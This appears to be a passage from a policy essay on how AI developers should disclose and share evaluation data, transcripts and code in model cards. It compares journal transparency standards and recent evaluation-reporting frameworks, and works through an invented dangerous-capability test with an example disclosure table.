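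If the developer in the invented example shares neither data nor code, it can say so in three sentences: "We will keep all 460 transcripts, their grades and the analysis code until 2036. Nobody outside the company can obtain them. No outsider has checked this result." If a three-sentence statement like this takes 15 minutes to write, a card with 30 evaluations needs 7.5 hours of writing. Screening the transcripts from all 30 evaluations for release would take about 2,300 hours.

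Readers would learn more from those sentences than from most model cards of 2025, which don't mention the records. A developer that doesn't mention its transcripts may have deleted them, kept them privately or shown them to a government institute. With the statement, readers know that the 42.0% depends entirely on the developer's word, and a regulator that can demand records knows which ones to ask for. The statement also commits the developer to keeping the files, so someone could still check the result after an accident.

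A model card's wording has to distinguish material that doesn't exist from material that is private. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short summary of a model's evaluations and fill it in for three models. The summary for OLMo 2, an open model, gives a safety score of 80.6 but lists its metric as "N.A.", although some metric must have produced the score. The entries for third-party risk assessments are also "N.A.", which could mean either that nobody has assessed the model or that the researchers found no assessment.

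Reuel and colleagues built their Evaluation Cards platform to make such gaps visible. It lists the missing fields for each result but gives no grades, pass marks or rankings. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in. Some fields may be empty because the database that supplies much of the platform's documentation had matching entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks.

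### What journals have tried

The closest precedent is the Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) Guidelines, standards that journals can adopt for the papers they publish. PsychOpen's *TOP Guidelines summary table* shows that the 2015 edition treats data and code as separate items, each with three levels. At Level I, the article states whether the material is available and where. At Level II, authors must post it in a trusted repository or declare an exception when they submit the paper. At Level III, someone also reproduces the analysis independently before publication.

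Level III turned out to be a design mistake. *TOP 2025* (Grant, Corker and colleagues, 2026) explains that reproducing an analysis takes both data and code, so the two items were not really independent at that level. The 2025 edition has three categories for each item: Disclosed, Shared and Cited, and Certified. Certification now means that an independent party has confirmed that the authors deposited and documented the material properly. Separate checks cover whether the results reproduce and whether the authors reported them selectively.

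The same evaluation can pass some of these checks and fail others. In the invented example, an outsider could certify that the repository contains 460 well-documented grades and reproduce the 42.0% from them, then discover from the test plan that the developer had left out five runs per item. If the model card described the result only as "independently verified", readers wouldn't know which check the outsider had done.

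In 2020 the Center for Open Science introduced the TOP Factor, which added up a journal's levels into a single number. Later research found problems with the reliability and validity of these scores, and the Center has discontinued them. Grant and colleagues add that the numbered levels wrongly implied that stricter was always better. In their example, a journal might require disclosure for data, sharing for code, and certified registration only for randomised trials. A similar mix would suit model cards, because analysis code is usually harmless to release but transcripts may not be.

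The comparison with journals has limits. A journal can refuse to publish a paper that breaks its rules, but a developer publishes its own model card, so someone else would have to enforce the rule. The 2025 guidelines also use "shared" to mean shared with the public, and they have no category for vetted access, which a developer would need for many tests of dangerous capabilities.

### Rules for AI evaluations

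Kelly and colleagues adapted the TOP Guidelines for randomised trials of AI use and arranged them in four levels. The table compares the three sets of rules:

| What happens | TOP 2015 | TOP 2025 | Kelly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers state what is available | Level I | Disclosed | Level 1, disclosure |
| They deposit the material | Level II | Shared and Cited | Level 2, sharing |
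| An outsider confirms that the deposit is complete | No separate level | Certified | Level 3, verification |
| An outsider reproduces the result | Level III | Separate check | Levels 3 and 4 |
| Outsiders try another analysis or collect new data | Replication only, as a separate item | Separate types of study | Level 4, repeatability |

Levels 3 and 4 overlap. Kelly and colleagues want an outsider to confirm at Level 3 that the code produces the reported results, but they list reproducibility again at Level 4. A single level for a whole study can also hide differences between its materials. The novice biology trial, for example, would reach Level 2 for its code but apparently not for its participant-level records.

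The more useful idea is that researchers should make stronger claims only when outsiders can verify more. Kelly and colleagues advise readers to be cautious about any study that reaches only Level 1. They acknowledge that their 33 guidelines may be too demanding for small teams, and that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. The guidelines also exclude benchmarks, so applying them to the 46-item test extends their scope.

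Reuel and colleagues cover the case in which a developer can't publish everything. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and drew up a draft checklist, which they are now putting to experts. It asks evaluators to publish their result files where possible. Otherwise, they should offer an alternative, such as controlled access, a representative sample or a way to run the test offline, and explain what outsiders still can't check. The checklist also asks about the following:

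- the conditions for getting the code
- how long the evaluators will keep unpublished files, and how someone could audit them
- whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results
- how they will correct errors after publication.

The live platform includes only part of the checklist, partly because Reuel and colleagues didn't want to burden evaluators with fields for information that nobody publishes. That is sensible for software that collects existing information, but a rule about access would have to require information that developers don't yet publish.

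*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, contains broader advice from Canada's AI safety institute. Under this guidance, evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default, and share more when the system could do more harm. They should withhold dangerous test content, methods for getting around safeguards, and enough test items to keep later models from training on them. Instead of releasing a dangerous dataset, they can describe how they built and validated it, and perhaps add synthetic examples.

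The institute distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the system's developer, who may each need a different amount of detail. This distinction allows for vetted access, which the TOP categories don't include. The institute also wants evaluators to give the formula or code they use to compute a score, and to identify any grading model and its prompt. However, its minimum requirements don't include stating whether outsiders can get the transcripts.

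Government guidance on this subject is still new. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the guide's practices are voluntary. Both NIST's draft and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) deal with automated tests, so a developer running a human uplift study needs other guidance.

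### Public data and code by default

One position is that developers should publish the data and code for every evaluation unless they give a reason for withholding a particular item. The best argument for it is that developers then can't choose who checks their work. Researchers whom no developer had appointed found the 25 faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, and they could do so only because they had the transcripts.

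Most published AI results also come from only one party, so readers have no other score to compare them with. Reuel and colleagues found that this was true of 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their collection. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The study did not account for chance, so some of these differences may mean little.

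A default also requires the developer to justify each item it withholds. If the developer in the invented example withholds its transcripts because they contain dangerous biology, it still has to publish the grades and the script. The main drawback of the rule is the work of screening the transcripts.

Grant and colleagues would allow exceptions for ethical, legal and proprietary concerns and for a lack of resources. These categories are so broad that a developer could write "proprietary" next to every item and comply with the rule without sharing anything. Grant and colleagues warn that standards can encourage compliance for show. The rule would be harder to evade if developers had to identify the sensitive content behind each exception and name a substitute, for example: "The answers to 31 items describe hazardous procedures, so we publish only their grades."

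When files are public, readers may also assume that someone has checked the result. But errors can go unnoticed in public code, as METR's mistaken penalty probably did. A developer can prevent this misunderstanding by stating which checks outsiders have done, or that they have done none.

### More access for weightier claims

Another position is that access should depend on how much a safety claim matters. A developer that says its model is below a danger threshold, and therefore releases it with weaker safeguards, exposes the public to harm if the claim is wrong. If the developer instead adds safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, an error in the test does much less harm. It therefore makes sense to check the reassuring claim more thoroughly.

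This approach also saves time. If three of a card's 30 evaluations support the release decision, screening only their transcripts takes about 230 hours instead of 2,300. A developer that can't spend that long on screening, or doesn't want outsiders to see the records, can make a weaker claim. In the invented example, it could write that the model scored 42.0% according to the developer's own grader and that nobody else has checked the grades, without concluding that the model is below the threshold.

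Developers would have an incentive to play down each test's importance. The developer in the invented example could describe the 42.0% as one input among many and base its decision on an "overall assessment" that nobody can recompute. A simple rule could prevent this by treating every test with a danger threshold as important. Some developers might then stop setting thresholds, so the rule would also have to require one for each serious risk.

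A minor test can become important later. A developer may run one this year and cite it next year as evidence that a new model is no more dangerous than the old one. By then, the developer may have deleted the transcripts. Developers should therefore keep the records of minor tests as well, even if they don't offer access to them at first.

The Canadian advice to share more about riskier systems is also hard to apply, because tests of the most serious risks often contain the most dangerous material. For a test on pathogens, any additional access will usually have to go to vetted reviewers, with little change for the public.

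### Detailed description and outside assessors

The third position is that developers should describe their evaluations thoroughly and let outside assessors see the rest. Its supporters can point out that most readers will never open a transcript and need a clear account of the test and the opinion of someone competent who has seen the records. An assessor can read dangerous answers without publishing them and report before the model's release, when a finding can still change the decision to release it.

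This position is the most likely to give false assurance. A long, accurate description can still omit what readers need to know. Even a card that meets all of STREAM's criteria may not state how many runs ended in refusals. An attestation can be just as uninformative, and its readers can't redo the work themselves, as they could with public data.

Disclosure about the assessor helps a little. The Canadian institute wants evaluators to state their relationship with the developer. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to declare all support from AI companies, including free access to models, and to say who had authority over the design, analysis and publication of the study.

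Dhar and colleagues suggest a more practical measure, a formal way for outsiders to challenge a result. The developer would provide a form, name the team responsible, and publish its criteria and deadlines for responding. If it confirmed an error, it would correct the report or run further tests. If a reader of the invented card suspected that the margin of 4.5 points was too narrow, the developer would have to answer by a set date. Dhar and colleagues also insist that reports should be easy to write, which is a reason to prefer a short form.

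Each position is strongest for different materials. Public release by default is reasonable for analysis code and for grades with random item labels, because the arguments for secrecy barely apply to them. Transcripts that contain dangerous material should go to an outside assessor, at least when the developer uses the result to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. For other private material, a reasonable minimum is to state plainly what access is available. Nobody has tried this combination on model cards, so its benefits and drawbacks are unknown.

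### A disclosure statement for the invented evaluation

In this version of the example, the developer follows that combination. It publishes the grades and the analysis code, and has let one outside reviewer read transcripts before release. Its model card could contain this table:

| Material | Does it exist? | Who can get it? | How? | Until | What has an outsider checked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
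| 46 test items, answer key and rubric | Yes | Vetted reviewers | On site, after a written request | 2036 | The items and answers in a sample of 75 runs |
| 460 transcripts | Yes, with the model's reasoning | Vetted reviewers | On site, after a written request | 2036 | 75 chosen at random by the reviewer, who found 3 correct answers marked wrong |
| Grade for each run | Yes | Anyone | Download, with a random label for each item | 2036 | Score of 42.0% confirmed; margin should be 10.1 points, not 4.5 |
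| List of all runs | Yes, 472 runs, including 12 that crashed and that we repeated | Anyone | Download, with file hashes | 2036 | Nothing |
| Analysis code | Yes | Anyone, except for the rubric in the grader's prompt | Public repository, with the version used | 2036 | Reviewer ran it on the stored grades and got 42.0% ± 4.5 |
| Running code | Yes | Vetted reviewers | On site; summary in this card | 2036 | Nothing |
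| Model version tested | Yes, without safeguards | Nobody outside the company | Not available | 2028 | Nothing |

Below the table, the developer would give its reasons for each restriction. The items and transcripts contain hazardous biology, the running code includes commercially valuable tools, and the model would answer dangerous requests from anyone who had it. The developer would also name the reviewer and say who chose and paid it, how much time it had for the review, and whether the developer could edit its findings.

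The last column shows where the evidence is thin. No outsider has checked the list of runs, so the developer could have left out unfavourable ones. Nobody outside the company can rerun the test on the same model, and after 2028 the developer may not be able to either. A reader who wants to know whether the harness held the model back would have to find a vetted reviewer willing to check.

The completed table also contradicts the developer's safety claim, because the corrected interval includes the danger threshold of 50%. The grading errors cast further doubt on the result. The developer has to change its conclusion to say that this test doesn't rule out the dangerous skill. The reviewer's findings belong next to the score, because many readers would miss the conflict if the developer put the table in an appendix and left the original conclusion in the main text.

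A developer can offer vetted access and still turn everyone down, so it should state who decides on requests and how quickly, and publish how many it has received and granted. Readers would learn more from "five requests, none granted" than from a promise to consider each request carefully. The developer should also date the table and keep earlier versions, since a reviewer may add checks after the release and the developer may withdraw files.

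A human uplift study needs different rows, such as a table of results for each participant, the chat logs, and the assessors' decisions. Its developer also has to plan access much earlier, because by the time it writes the model card, it may already have promised participants in the consent forms that it would never share their records with anyone. Kelly and colleagues recommend asking participants for separate consent to different uses of their data.
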